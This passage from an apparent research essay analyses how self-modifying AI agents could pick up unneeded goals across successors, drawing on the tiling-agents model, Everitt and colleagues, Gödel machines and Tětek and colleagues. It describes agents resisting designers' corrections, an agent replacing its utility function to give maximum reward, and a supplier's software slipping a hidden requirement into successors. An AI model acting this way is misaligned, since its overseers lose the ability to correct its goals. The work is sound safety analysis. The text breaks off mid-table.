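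These arguments support accumulation better than they support the survival of the original goal. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser first gives its programmers' wishes and paperclips equal weight. It then gives one-third weight each to paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity, and later adds a huge penalty for giving in to blackmail. Each new weight reduces the share left for paperclips. A successor in the 2013 model can't make this trade-off, because *G* remains a condition that every consequential outcome must meet.

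An agent that adds a goal as part of a trade can end up opposing its original one. In one case, the paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Both comply, because by their current utility functions the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change looked worthwhile when the agent made it, but the goal drift that began with adding thumbtacks has left the former paperclip maximiser wanting fewer paperclips.

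Miller and colleagues make their strongest claim about what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AGIs with the same technology compete to survive, don't coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall even slightly behind. They argue that nearly all the weight would move from an AGI's original goal to whatever best influences other agents. They support this with a series of game-theoretic examples but give no data on how often real systems would face such conditions.

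### Can a subgoal become a goal in its own right?

A third way for a barnacle to form would be for a subgoal to outlive its purpose, like a fuel rule in an electric car. Yudkowsky considered this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), twelve years before the draft with Herreshoff, and mostly argued that a well-designed AI would avoid it. In his design, only the top-level goals, or "supergoals", have value of their own. A subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another, and it gets its value from whatever it leads to.

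In his example, an outcome is worth 14.81 and some event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the outcome's value later falls to 10.06, the event's value automatically falls to 8.35. If the outcome becomes worthless, so does the event, because the agent has no separate store of value that could make the subgoal persist.

Yudkowsky warns programmers against building up extra goals in an AI themselves. For example, programmers who want a young AI to concentrate on improving itself might make self-improvement an independent supergoal. But they want the improvement only because a more capable AI could do more good later. The AI should value self-improvement for the same reason, so that it stops valuing it when that reason no longer applies.

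Yudkowsky also discusses "habituation", in which shortcuts that serve a subgoal accumulate and keep operating after the subgoal has lapsed. For example, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53, and the AI learns to begin every answer with "six". When the programmer asks at 7:13 one day, the AI replies that it is 6:13. Yudkowsky expected an AI to regard this as an ordinary mistake and guard against it, partly by recording which subgoal each shortcut serves. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent.

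In a footnote he makes an exception for habits that affect decisions to modify the goal system itself, which he considers a real route to catastrophe. Barnacles also enter through such habits. The school-run program can notice that the fuel gauge has become useless if its habit is only to check the gauge. But if the habit leads it to write a fuel requirement into its successor's goal, the successor will judge its own code by a standard that includes fuel.

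The same distinction limits Yudkowsky's more general argument against stray features. He writes that a feature persists in a self-modifying AI only if the AI can justify it under its current goals, and that the AI would eventually reinvent any justified feature that someone deleted. The AI would therefore keep a fast sorting algorithm but drop an arbitrary subgoal. But an agent that requires *G* ∧ *B* can trivially justify *B*, because *B* is part of what it wants.

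Yudkowsky hoped to extend the test to supergoals by having the AI treat even its own top-level code as evidence of what the programmers thought it should want. Such an AI could discard *B* if it found that nobody had wanted it. The agents in the 2013 model have no such standard outside their own goals, so Yudkowsky's earlier design is an alternative to that model and doesn't show how its agents would behave.

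### Would a competent suggester propose additions?

One might object that extra goals would pile up only if the suggester were surprisingly bad. Each extra requirement gives the successor more to prove before it can act, so a competent suggester would leave it out. A shortcut, such as trying only pairs with the larger number first, could instead go into the successor's own suggester, where it would save time and the successor could still try other pairs if the search failed.

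This is a good reason to expect fewer barnacles from better suggesters, but it doesn't account for the difference between A0's proofs and A1's. An addition makes it harder for A0 to justify its actions, but A1 usually needs only one more line to justify building A0. If A0 provably never acts, A1's task is even easier, because it doesn't have to trust A0's proofs and so the Löbian obstacle never arises. A suggester that searched for designs with short proofs could therefore favour very restricted successors.

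A suggester that learned from results would do better, since it could stop proposing additions that had cost money. It would learn nothing from additions that hadn't yet cost anything, such as a ban on ferries in a town that has none. The verifier is also meant to keep the agent from having to depend on a competent suggester, so it only partly succeeds if the agent needs one to keep its goal system free of unneeded goals.

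How fast barnacles accumulate therefore depends on facts about the suggester that the 2013 model leaves open. If one rewrite in a thousand introduces a choice-altering barnacle, ten thousand rewrites will introduce about ten, enough to reduce the 1,000 school-run plans to about 349. If the rate is one in a million, which is equally compatible with every proof in the model, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that even one barnacle will appear.

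## Can an added goal do harm if the original goal is still met?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this gap "a disturbing hidden instability", although they held that successors would still satisfy the original goal. Both claims can be true because the proof guarantees only that a successor will either meet *G* or do nothing of consequence. An added goal can therefore do harm by making the agent do nothing, or by controlling what it does about anything *G* doesn't cover.

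### The cost of doing nothing

Suppose health officials ask an agent for a vaccine during an epidemic. *G* requires a safe vaccine that prevents at least 90 per cent of infections, with a dose for everyone in the country by 1 March. An earlier version's suggester happened to consider only vaccines that keep at room temperature, and keeping at room temperature has since become a requirement. The agent now finds a vaccine that meets *G* but has to be kept frozen, so it rejects the vaccine and keeps looking. If it finds no acceptable vaccine, the result is the null outcome, which its parent accepted in advance as harmless.

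The modified agent is harmless only in the sense that it leaves things no worse than they would have been without it. People keep dying of a disease that the original agent could have stopped. The loss is greater if the officials were relying on the agent and funded no other project. A single added goal can cause this loss, long before a line of successors runs out of acceptable actions.

The added goal can also lead to deaths when the agent succeeds. If the frozen vaccine was ready in October and the agent holds out until February, when it finds one that keeps at room temperature, it still meets the deadline. Finishing four months earlier would not have scored any higher under *G*.

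### What the goal leaves open

Suppose the successor now requires a trillion glass marbles as well as the vaccine. At five grams each, the marbles weigh five million tonnes. The vaccine arrives on time and there is enough for everyone. But the agent has also bought up glass, fuel and furnace time that people wanted for windows, bottles and insulin vials, none of which *G* mentions.

A satisficer that requires only *G* might also waste glass, but it has no reason to prefer wasteful plans, and its suggester would probably find a less wasteful one first. With the barnacle, the agent rejects every plan that doesn't include the marbles, so it can't make the vaccine without wasting the glass.

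*Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warns that when an objective depends on only some variables, an optimising system will often set the others to extreme values. This may be very bad if people care about any of those other variables. A satisficer is less prone to this because it can stop once it has done enough, but it loses that protection if the requirement itself is extreme.

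*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a mathematical version. It models a world with limited resources and an agent whose goal covers only some of the attributes that people value. Under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising any fixed goal of this kind eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, wherever they started. The result doesn't apply directly to the vaccine agent, which can stop when it has made enough doses and marbles, but it shows why it matters whether an agent's goals can be fully met.

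An added goal can make a satisficer's demands grow. Suppose the successor requires a jar of 1,000 marbles and also requires the stock to double every year for thirty years. The final stock would be 1,000 × 2³⁰, or about 1.1 trillion marbles. Requiring the stock to double every year forever would be safer in the 2013 model. No plan could meet that requirement on a finite planet, so the agent could never justify acting.

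### How completely would the goal have to be specified?

The guarantee protects whatever *G* states. If the officials had included a spending limit of £2 billion, every successor would have to respect it as strictly as the vaccine's safety. At a penny each, a trillion marbles cost £10 billion, so a successor that required them could no longer do anything, leaving the officials with the glass but no vaccine.

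| What *G* requires | Successor that requires only *G* | Successor that also requires a trillion marbles |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine | Makes the vaccine | Makes the vaccine and uses five million tonnes of glass |
| The vaccine, for at most £2 billion | Makes the vaccine within budget | Does nothing, unless it can get glass without paying |
| The vaccine, with no other change to the world | Does nothing | Does nothing |

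An agent could get around the spending limit by seizing the glass instead of buying it. A ban on all side effects would prevent this, but it would also rule out the vaccine, since nobody can make millions of doses without using and moving materials.

*Law Informs Code* argues that any explicit reward function will leave out some relevant goals, and that nobody can list in advance how desirable every possible action would be. If so, no practical *G* will exclude every harmful addition. But a few limits on money, energy, land and the use of force could rule out most of the large harms without listing everything people value, though someone would have to define those limits well enough for the agent to prove that it had obeyed them.

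### Parasites

In an online discussion of tiling agents, a commenter, apparently Tim Tyler, asked how a "monoculture" of near-identical successors would resist parasites. In biology, the commenter wrote, parents mostly can't trust their descendants, and the real problem is to stop parasites from overrunning them. The commenter added that nature's most common solution is sexual reproduction, which produces varied offspring, and that it seemed unwise to define the problem in a way that rules this out.

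One reply was that in nature it doesn't matter what descendants do as long as they multiply, whereas an agent with its own goals needs descendants that keep those goals. Another was that exploitation by parasites is a kind of behaviour, so the question of how to trust a successor already covers it.

The second reply is right about parasites that would make a successor miss *G*, but a parasite need not interfere with *G*. Suppose a glass company writes software that the vaccine agent's suggester uses, and the software proposes successors that buy glass only from that company. The successors still make the vaccine, so the proof still succeeds. The company has to succeed only once, because later versions will enforce the requirement themselves. If it fails, it can try again on the next version, whose verifier has the same gap.

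Varied successors would be harder to exploit in this way, but the variation could also damage *G*. A species can tolerate harmful variation because some of its many members survive when parasites kill the others, but a single line of successors has no spare members. The objection is therefore right that the 2013 model has a weakness, but fixing it with variation would sacrifice the reliability that the model was meant to provide.

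### Will advanced agents have an original goal?

Some people doubt that advanced agents will have a fixed top-level goal. They expect learning systems to have a range of values that vary with the situation and change as the system encounters new situations. They accept that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but point out that this doesn't explain why an agent would come to have one. On this view, it is inaccurate to describe such agents as having an original goal plus additions, because they have no definite list of goals to add to.

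Defenders of fixed goals reply that shifting goals tend to become stable. One of them imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human Alice might find a cure or chain the werewolf up, or the two might agree to become a single creature that pursues a compromise between their goals. Any of these outcomes would make the goals more stable.

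This is a plausible reason to expect an agent's goals to settle after a period of change, but any barnacles it has at that point, however arbitrary, may settle with them. A compromise can also be worse than an added goal. Each version of Alice gives up some of what she wanted, so neither has a guarantee like the one that protects *G*.

In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes adopting a goal from possessing one. A system possesses a goal if its own processes, such as inference and memory consolidation, would regenerate roughly the same goal after someone deleted its explicit statement. The regenerated goal must control the system's behaviour, so repeating the old words isn't enough. Goertzel thinks systems called OmegaClaw can possess goals in this sense because a goal they pursue pervades their long-term memory, which then guides their actions and self-modifications.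 He considers his OpenClaw agents much less capable of this because their memory guides them in more limited ways.

If Goertzel is right, a list of written requirements is a poor guide to which unneeded goals a system has picked up. An engineer could delete the line that tells the system to collect marbles and find it collecting them again a week later. A goal newly written into the code might also have little effect if the rest of the system didn't support it.

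Making the marbles uses the same amount of glass whether the goal comes from a line of code or a learned habit. Even if a system never had a fixed goal, people can still compare what it now pursues with what they wanted from it. But they can't rely on the proof that *G* survives, because the proof requires an explicit *G*. If systems lack fixed goals, then, the 2013 model applies less well to them, but unneeded goals can still do just as much harm.

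### When is a new goal an improvement?

A growing set of goals may also be a sign of maturity. Suppose someone with ordinary moral values, such as being kind and not stealing, has to choose between charities. Those values don't settle the question, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. This helps her choose, but it also has implications for stealing and kindness, so she looks for cases where it conflicts with her older values. When she finds one, she can revise the new principle, restrict it to charitable giving or reject it. Some people who doubt that agents will have fixed goals expect learning systems to go through something similar.

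Suppose the vaccine agent's successor also requires every volunteer in its trials to give informed consent. The 2013 criterion can't distinguish this requirement from a barnacle such as the marbles. Most people would welcome the requirement and object to the marbles, but both turn *G* into *G* ∧ *B*, and both might make the agent reject the fastest way of producing a vaccine.

One difference is that the consent requirement settles how the agent may treat its volunteers, which *G* left open. The requirement also has an independent justification, because people have an interest in deciding what happens to their bodies. If the agent later tested its vaccines entirely on laboratory tissue, that justification would no longer apply and the agent could drop the rule. An agent that requires marbles has no justification for them apart from the requirement itself.

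But this test needs a standard outside the new goal. If an agent says it collects marbles because they are beautiful, someone must still judge whether beauty justifies taking glass from hospitals. If the agent judges by its own revised goals, it may approve anything it has already added. Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of treating the top-level code as evidence of what the programmers wanted would provide an outside standard, as would asking the people affected. Those people might endorse the consent rule even though nobody thought to include it in *G*. Goertzel would also moderate changes to goals instead of forbidding them all.

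### What a catastrophe would require

Most unneeded goals would be a nuisance at worst. A catastrophe would probably require the agent to modify itself repeatedly without people approving each change. A single bad rewrite could be enough, for example by adding a goal that requires a trillion marbles, but repeated rewrites give harmful goals many more chances to appear. Early forms of self-modification already exist. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own codebases, producing a branching tree of versions in which those with higher scores on software engineering tests are favoured. A version could keep its score while picking up habits that the tests don't measure, although that is still a long way from an agent that rewrites its own goals unsupervised.

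The original goal would also have to leave something important unprotected. This is the easiest condition to meet if *Law Informs Code* is right that explicit goals are always incomplete.

The added goals would then have to require a lot of resources, though they needn't mention them. For example, a rule that the agent must check every calculation a billion times doesn't mention electricity, but following it could use a great deal. *The Selfish Machine* summarises the argument, associated with Omohundro and Bostrom, that accumulating resources and preserving oneself are useful for many different goals. But a satisficer with a modest requirement needs few resources, and following a rule about which of two numbers comes first takes almost none. Nobody knows what share of added goals would require a lot. The agent would also need enough money or power to obtain the resources, which a program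 with a small fixed budget would lack.

Finally, reviewers would have to miss the problem or be unable to correct it. They could easily miss it if they looked only at the vaccine. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes a similar problem, in which clinical AI systems that repeatedly refine their own behaviour can get worse without the decline showing up in standard evaluation metrics. The finding is about performance, not added goals, but it shows that a familiar measure of success can be a poor check on a system that changes itself.

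A better review would look at what the agent is using as well as what it is achieving. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* considers having a person change the agent's goal at regular intervals, depending on how resources are currently allocated. That person would notice the glass. But an agent that already required marbles couldn't justify helping anyone remove that requirement, just as it couldn't approve a successor without it. It could justify letting people switch it off before it had done anything of consequence, since the result would be the null outcome, but it might no longer be able to justify this once it had begun buying glass.

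## Does the problem change when the agent maximises expected utility?

The agents in the 2013 model are satisficers, which accept any outcome that meets their goal, so they have no reason to object to a successor that accepts only some of those outcomes. A maximiser compares plans, so it can object to a successor that would pick a worse one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark in their draft that a term added to a utility function leads to a worse result by the old goals whenever it changes a choice. This holds unless the two plans are equally good by the old goals. The loss gives a maximiser, unlike a satisficer, a reason to reject unneeded goals. How well this protects the maximiser depends on how large the loss is and whether the agent can detect it.

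### How much can an added term cost?

Suppose the original agent maximises *U* and its successor maximises *U* + *wB*. Here *B* is a score for something the original goal didn't call for, and *w* is the weight the successor gives it. Let *x* be the plan with the highest *U*, and let *y* be the plan the successor picks. Since the successor picks *y* over *x*,

$$U(y) + wB(y) \ge U(x) + wB(x)$$

Rearranging gives a limit on how much *U* the successor can lose:

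$$U(x) - U(y) \le w\,[B(y) - B(x)] \le w \times \mathrm{range}(B)$$

The range of *B* is the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. The successor gives up *U* only in exchange for more *wB*, so it can give up at most *w* times the range of *B*. The same argument works when outcomes are uncertain, with expected values in place of *U* and *B*.

For example, plan P has *U* = 100 and *B* = 0, while plan Q has *U* = 97 and *B* = 5. The original agent picks P. The successor's choice depends on the weight:

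| Weight *w* | Successor's score for P | Successor's score for Q | Choice | Loss in *U* | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 99.5 | P | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | Either | 0 or 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | Q | 3 | 5 |

The plans tie at a weight of 0.6, so a successor may pick Q and lose exactly as much as the limit allows. Therefore, no lower limit would hold in every case.

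An added term like this is less restrictive than the extra condition in *G* ∧ *B*, which could leave an agent with no acceptable action. A successor that maximises *U* + *B* values Q's extra feature, but it would still choose P if P's *U* were 103. But the limit on lost *U* is useful only if *w* and the range of *B* are both small. At a weight of 1,000, the successor could lose up to 5,000 and would treat *B* almost as an absolute requirement. If *B* counts glass marbles, with no maximum, the loss has no limit.

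The calculation also leaves out everything *U* doesn't measure. Suppose plan R has *U* = 100, like P, but *B* = 5 because it turns a hospital's supply of glass into marbles. A successor with any positive weight on *B* prefers R to P. Choosing R doesn't reduce *U*, so the original agent has no objection, even though R harms the hospital. A maximiser can therefore still acquire barnacles that determine its choice between plans with equal *U*.

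### Which maximisers would reject the change?

At a weight of 1, the successor would choose Q and lower the original goal's utility by 3 units. Whether the original agent rejects this successor depends on how the agent predicts and scores its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, given everything that has happened so far.

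A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by whatever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and it takes into account how a modification will change its later choices. Applied to P and Q, these definitions give three different verdicts on the change from *U* to *U* + *B*:

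| Agent | Score for keeping *U* | Score for changing to *U* + *B* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 102, by the new utility function | Changes |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100, because it wrongly expects to choose P afterwards | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 97 | Keeps *U* |

The hedonistic agent has an incentive to go much further than adding *B*. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for making legal moves and winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. Because it judges the change by the new function, which rates every future as perfect, it makes the change and loses interest in chess. The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it could make a disastrous change by accident, since it doesn't expect changes to its utility function to affect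 its behaviour.

The realistic agent is the one that Omohundro's argument for goal preservation needs. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about it under these conditions:

- The agent correctly predicts how each modification will affect its later choices.
- It judges the results by its present utility function.
- Its initial policy is exactly optimal by that standard.
- Its utility function and its beliefs about the environment depend on what it does in the world and what it observes, and not on the modifications themselves.

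The agent earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, step *t* counts for γ^(*t*−1) times as much as the first. Let π₁ be the initial policy, π_t the policy in use at step *t*, and *h*_t the history up to that point. *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) is the expected discounted utility of taking action *a* after history *h*, as judged by the original utility function. Then, at every step,

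$$Q_1\bigl(h_t,\,\pi_t(h_t)\bigr) = Q_1\bigl(h_t,\,\pi_1(h_t)\bigr)$$

However many times the agent has rewritten itself, its current policy serves the original goal exactly as well as the initial policy would have. The proof is by induction. If the current policy is optimal, the next policy it selects must be optimal too. Every observation has some chance of occurring in the model, so a next policy that did worse after any one of them would lower the expected total utility.

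This result rules out the successor that would choose Q, but not all barnacles. Everitt and colleagues describe their realistic agents as "essentially" non-modifying because the agents may still make changes that don't lower expected utility. They count this as an advantage, since an agent might want to rewrite itself to run faster while behaving the same way. But switching to a successor that prefers R to P doesn't lower expected utility by the original standard either, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

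The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may behave badly in a situation it could reach only through actions it will never take. Suppose the school-run program will never drive to the port because the school is in the other direction. A new version could refuse to board ferries without lowering expected utility. But if there is a small chance that the family will move to an island, the refusal does lower expected utility, so the program rejects it.

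The agent protects everything in its original utility function, including mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. An agent that starts with an unneeded term in its utility function will also protect that term. A successor with *U* + *B* would refuse to return to plain *U*, because by its own standards it would be swapping a plan worth 102 for one worth 100.

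### A rule against changes that gain nothing

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved a related result in 2012. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, Hibbard's agent modifies itself only if the change would increase its expected utility. An agent that already follows an optimal policy can't increase its expected utility by changing, so it doesn't modify itself.

Everitt and colleagues present their theorem as an improvement because it doesn't depend on this rule. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties. Their result is more useful for safety because it rules out harmful changes under any optimal policy.

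The rule about strict gains does help prevent barnacles, though. The marble plan, R, and plan P both have *U* = 100, so a realistic agent that breaks ties arbitrarily might build the successor that would choose R over P. An agent that changes only for a strict gain would not build it. Everitt and colleagues note that the rule protects even an ignorant agent, because that agent never expects to gain by modifying itself.

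The rule stops protecting the agent once self-modification offers a real improvement. An agent with limited computing power can usually gain from better code, and that code might come with a barnacle. Suppose the agent's present program is slow and finds only plans worth 90. It receives a design for a faster program that would find both P and Q, but would choose Q because it maximises *U* + *B*. Adopting this design raises *U* from 90 to 97, a strict gain. An exact maximiser would still reject the design if the same program were available without *B*, since that version would reach 100, but an agent that had only the one design would be right to accept it.

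### When is an improvement good enough?

A satisficer that accepts any plan with a *U* above 95 will accept Q even when P is available, and will accept a successor that would choose Q. It could equally accept P, so the plan it adopts depends on which one its untrusted suggester proposes. Measuring expected utility therefore doesn't protect an agent unless it also compares each option with the best alternative.

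The Gödel machine, a well-known design for a self-improving program, sits between these two positions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented it in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part works on the machine's task, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for replacement programs, each paired with a proof about it. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards, the resources that computing uses and the initial program.

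The machine switches to a replacement program as soon as it proves that switching immediately would give higher utility than keeping the current one. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The replacement can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff criticise this rule in the 2013 draft because it requires only an improvement on the present program, not the best one. The present program's performance then works like a satisficer's fixed standard, which is 90 in the example above. The faster code could add 10 units and *B* would take away 3, so the program with the barnacle would still beat the standard by 7. The worse the present program is, the larger the loss it can accept from a barnacle that comes with an improvement.

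Schmidhuber replies that the standard is higher than it looks, because a machine that keeps its current program will continue to search, so the value of keeping it includes any better replacements the machine might find later. If the machine proves that switching is better than this, it has also proved that it shouldn't wait for something better. He therefore claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

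Suppose the machine can keep the design with the barnacle in reserve while it searches for another month, at a cost of 1 unit of utility. It has a probability *q* of finding the same fast program without *B*. Waiting is then worth

$$100q + 97(1-q) - 1 = 96 + 3q$$

Switching now is worth 97, so the machine should wait if *q* is more than one in three and otherwise switch. If it switches, it has a good reason to acquire the barnacle, because a cleaner program wasn't worth searching for. But its successor will protect *B* from then on. The successor scores P at 100 and Q at 102, so it will reject the clean version if that turns up later.

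Schmidhuber's answer therefore stops the machine from accepting a barnacle that would lose more utility than looking for a design without it, at least where the machine can prove the necessary facts. But those facts include the results of a search it hasn't carried out. If all it can prove is that waiting is worth no more than 100, it can't justify switching to a program worth 97, so it rejects the program's faster code along with the barnacle. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. A strict reading of the rule keeps out most barnacles by blocking many useful rewrites, while a loose reading allows both.

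### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents only estimate utilities, so they can miss a small loss. The successor with a weight of 0.5 looks harmless because it prefers P to Q. But suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the alternative to P will instead be a plan with *U* = 98 and *B* = 5. The successor would score this plan at 100.5 and choose it, losing 2 units of utility. The expected loss is 2 per cent of 2, or 0.04. An exact maximiser would reject the successor to avoid this loss, but an agent whose estimates are accurate only to within 0.05 might accept it.

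Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, work out how much such an agent could lose. They use the model of Everitt and colleagues but relax the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. In their main case, the agent is an ε-optimiser, which means that the total discounted utility it expects is at most ε below the best it could achieve. They assume that it can modify itself in any way at any time, that it runs forever and that no human corrects it.

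Their theorem limits how much expected utility the agent can have lost by step *t*, compared with going back to its initial policy at that point:

$$\text{loss at step } t \le \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second quantity, 1/(1 − γ), is the most utility any agent could earn from that step onwards, so the agent can't lose more. The first quantity grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* is worth only γ^(*t*−1)δ at the start, and an ε-optimiser may overlook anything worth less than ε then. It can therefore accept a large loss if it comes late enough.

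With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 units. Suppose ε is 0.01, or a thousandth of this.

| Step | Largest possible loss | Share of everything the agent could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues show that the theorem is not overly pessimistic by constructing an agent that comes close to its limit. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and a numbered series of policies, each of which selects the next. With the figures above, its policies choose the good action for 66 steps and the worthless one forever after. The agent is still within 0.01 of optimal when it starts, because the rewards it misses from step 67 onwards add up to less than 0.01 after discounting.

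With heavier discounting, the loss can become complete sooner. If the discount factor is 0.99 and ε is again a thousandth of the total, this can't happen until step 689. An agent with a finite life and no discounting would avoid the exponential growth. By the same reasoning, its expected loss from any later step onwards could never exceed ε. Tětek and colleagues leave a full analysis of that case to future work.

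Self-modification matters here because it removes the code that would have kept the agent close to optimal. An agent with fixed code that met the ε standard in every situation would never fall more than ε short of optimal. A self-modifying agent may meet the standard on its first day and then replace itself with a version that later fails to meet it. The theorem applies to any change in policy, so it covers both goal drift and barnacles. For example, an ε-optimiser could approve a successor that acquires an overwhelming preference for marbles, provided the preference takes effect only at step 67.

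The theorem also limits only the average loss, so a rare event can cause a complete failure much earlier. Suppose a successor works perfectly unless its first observation is a particular one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, after which it never earns anything again. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would then lose 9 units, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 could accept this successor too. Tětek and colleagues use a similar example to show that no equally strong guarantee holds for each possible sequence of events.

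If ε is zero, the theorem reduces to the one that Everitt and colleagues proved, although Tětek and colleagues say it then holds with probability one rather than for every possible sequence of observations. The two versions should agree at any given step, since both models give every observation a positive probability. The distinction would matter for an agent that was completely certain about something. For example, if the school-run program assigned probability one to the family staying inland, a ban on ferries would not lower its expected utility at all.

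### Wrong beliefs do less harm over time

An agent can also choose perfectly but have flawed knowledge. Tětek and colleagues consider three such errors: the agent's utility function may be off by up to ε at each step, its probabilities for its next observation may be off by up to ε, or it may discount the future too steeply. In each case the agent can lose utility, but the limit on the loss doesn't grow as it modifies itself.

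| Kind of error | Limit on the loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | From 0.01 at step 1 to 10 at step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong probabilities | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

The loss stays within a fixed limit because the agent still maximises its utility function exactly, even though that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent won't accept a successor that does worse by its present standards, so the original error doesn't get worse. If that error is an unneeded term in the utility function, the agent keeps the term but doesn't add others that would lower its expected utility as measured by its current function.

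A general lemma from Tětek and colleagues also gives the limit for *U* + *wB*. If an agent's valuation of every policy is within some distance of the correct value, a perfect maximiser loses at most twice that distance, because it may overrate a bad policy by the full distance and underrate the best one by the same amount. At a weight of 1, the term *B* in the example runs from 0 to 5. Subtracting 2.5 from *B* everywhere changes no choices, and *B* then distorts the value of any plan by at most 2.5, so the limit is again 5. If the successor is itself only an ε-optimiser, its possible loss at the start rises to 5 + ε.

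A fixed limit can still be high, as excessive discounting shows. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, so an agent could earn up to 100 units, but the agent uses 0.9. It might choose a benefit that lasts six or seven steps over one that starts afterwards and lasts forever. By the correct standard, it would lose about 87 of the 100 units. It would make this choice whether or not it could modify itself, so the loss comes from the discounting error, not from self-modification.

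Errors in the utility function can harm the agent even when they are random. In a simple environment described by Tětek and colleagues, random errors make the agent lose, on average, a quarter of the worst-case amount. When different errors are combined, the limits on their losses add together, and the total can grow exponentially if the agent's choices are even slightly imperfect.

These are worst cases, and the authors don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this far or this fast. They also assume a fixed maximum error, whereas real mistakes would vary in size, with large ones probably less common. An agent that knew its own judgement was unreliable might be more reluctant to modify itself, but they point out that it would make the same sort of mistakes in that reasoning too. They still consider the possibility of exponential decline worrying for a system meant to run for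 a long time.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) considers it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems and suggests estimating and minimising the probability of failure. This suits agents that can't calculate exactly, but the estimate would have to cover the distant future, because the agent that fails at step 67 has no chance of failing in its first 66 steps.

### What protects the original goal in each result?

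The results rely on different assumptions to keep an unneeded term out or limit its cost, so each fails in a different way:

| Result | What does the protecting | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Loss limit for *U* + *wB* | The small size of the added term | Costly terms with a large weight or range |
| Everitt and colleagues' theorem | Foresight and exact optimisation by the present utility function | Terms that cost the original goal nothing |
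| Hibbard's result | Refusal to change without a strict gain | Terms that come with a real improvement |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Proof that switching beats continuing to search | Terms that cost less than finding a cleaner design |
| Tětek and colleagues on wrong knowledge | Exact optimisation of slightly wrong standards | Errors that were there from the start |
| Tětek and colleagues on imperfect choices | A limit on the loss as valued at the start | Large losses that are distant or unlikely |

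Exact optimisation matters most for a real system, because it lets an agent reject a barnacle that would lower its expected utility only slightly. Tětek and colleagues think that perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge are probably unattainable in any complex environment. A practical maximiser would therefore reject barnacles that it could foresee causing a large loss, but it could still acquire those that cause a small one, much as a satisficer can.

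## Would copying the goal exactly prevent it?

To stop the agent from changing its goal, engineers could write a rule into the first version that every successor must copy the original goal, *G*, symbol for symbol. The rule has to say that the successor's goal consists of *G* and nothing else. If the goal only had to contain *G*, a successor that requires *G* ∧ *B* would pass, even though *B* is an addition.

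### The case for copying

With that wording, the rule works well in the register problem. Four goals pass the 2013 criterion there, but only one has the same text as *G*. A1 can identify it by comparing two files, without a theorem about consequences, so the untrusted suggester can't get a different goal accepted with a clever proof.

Digital files can also last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The simplest method is to keep several copies and reset any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose the goal takes up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, one estimate for ordinary computer memory. If the agent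 corrects the copies every night, an error survives only when the same bit flips in most copies on the same day.

| Copies | Average time until an error survives | Chance of a surviving error within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
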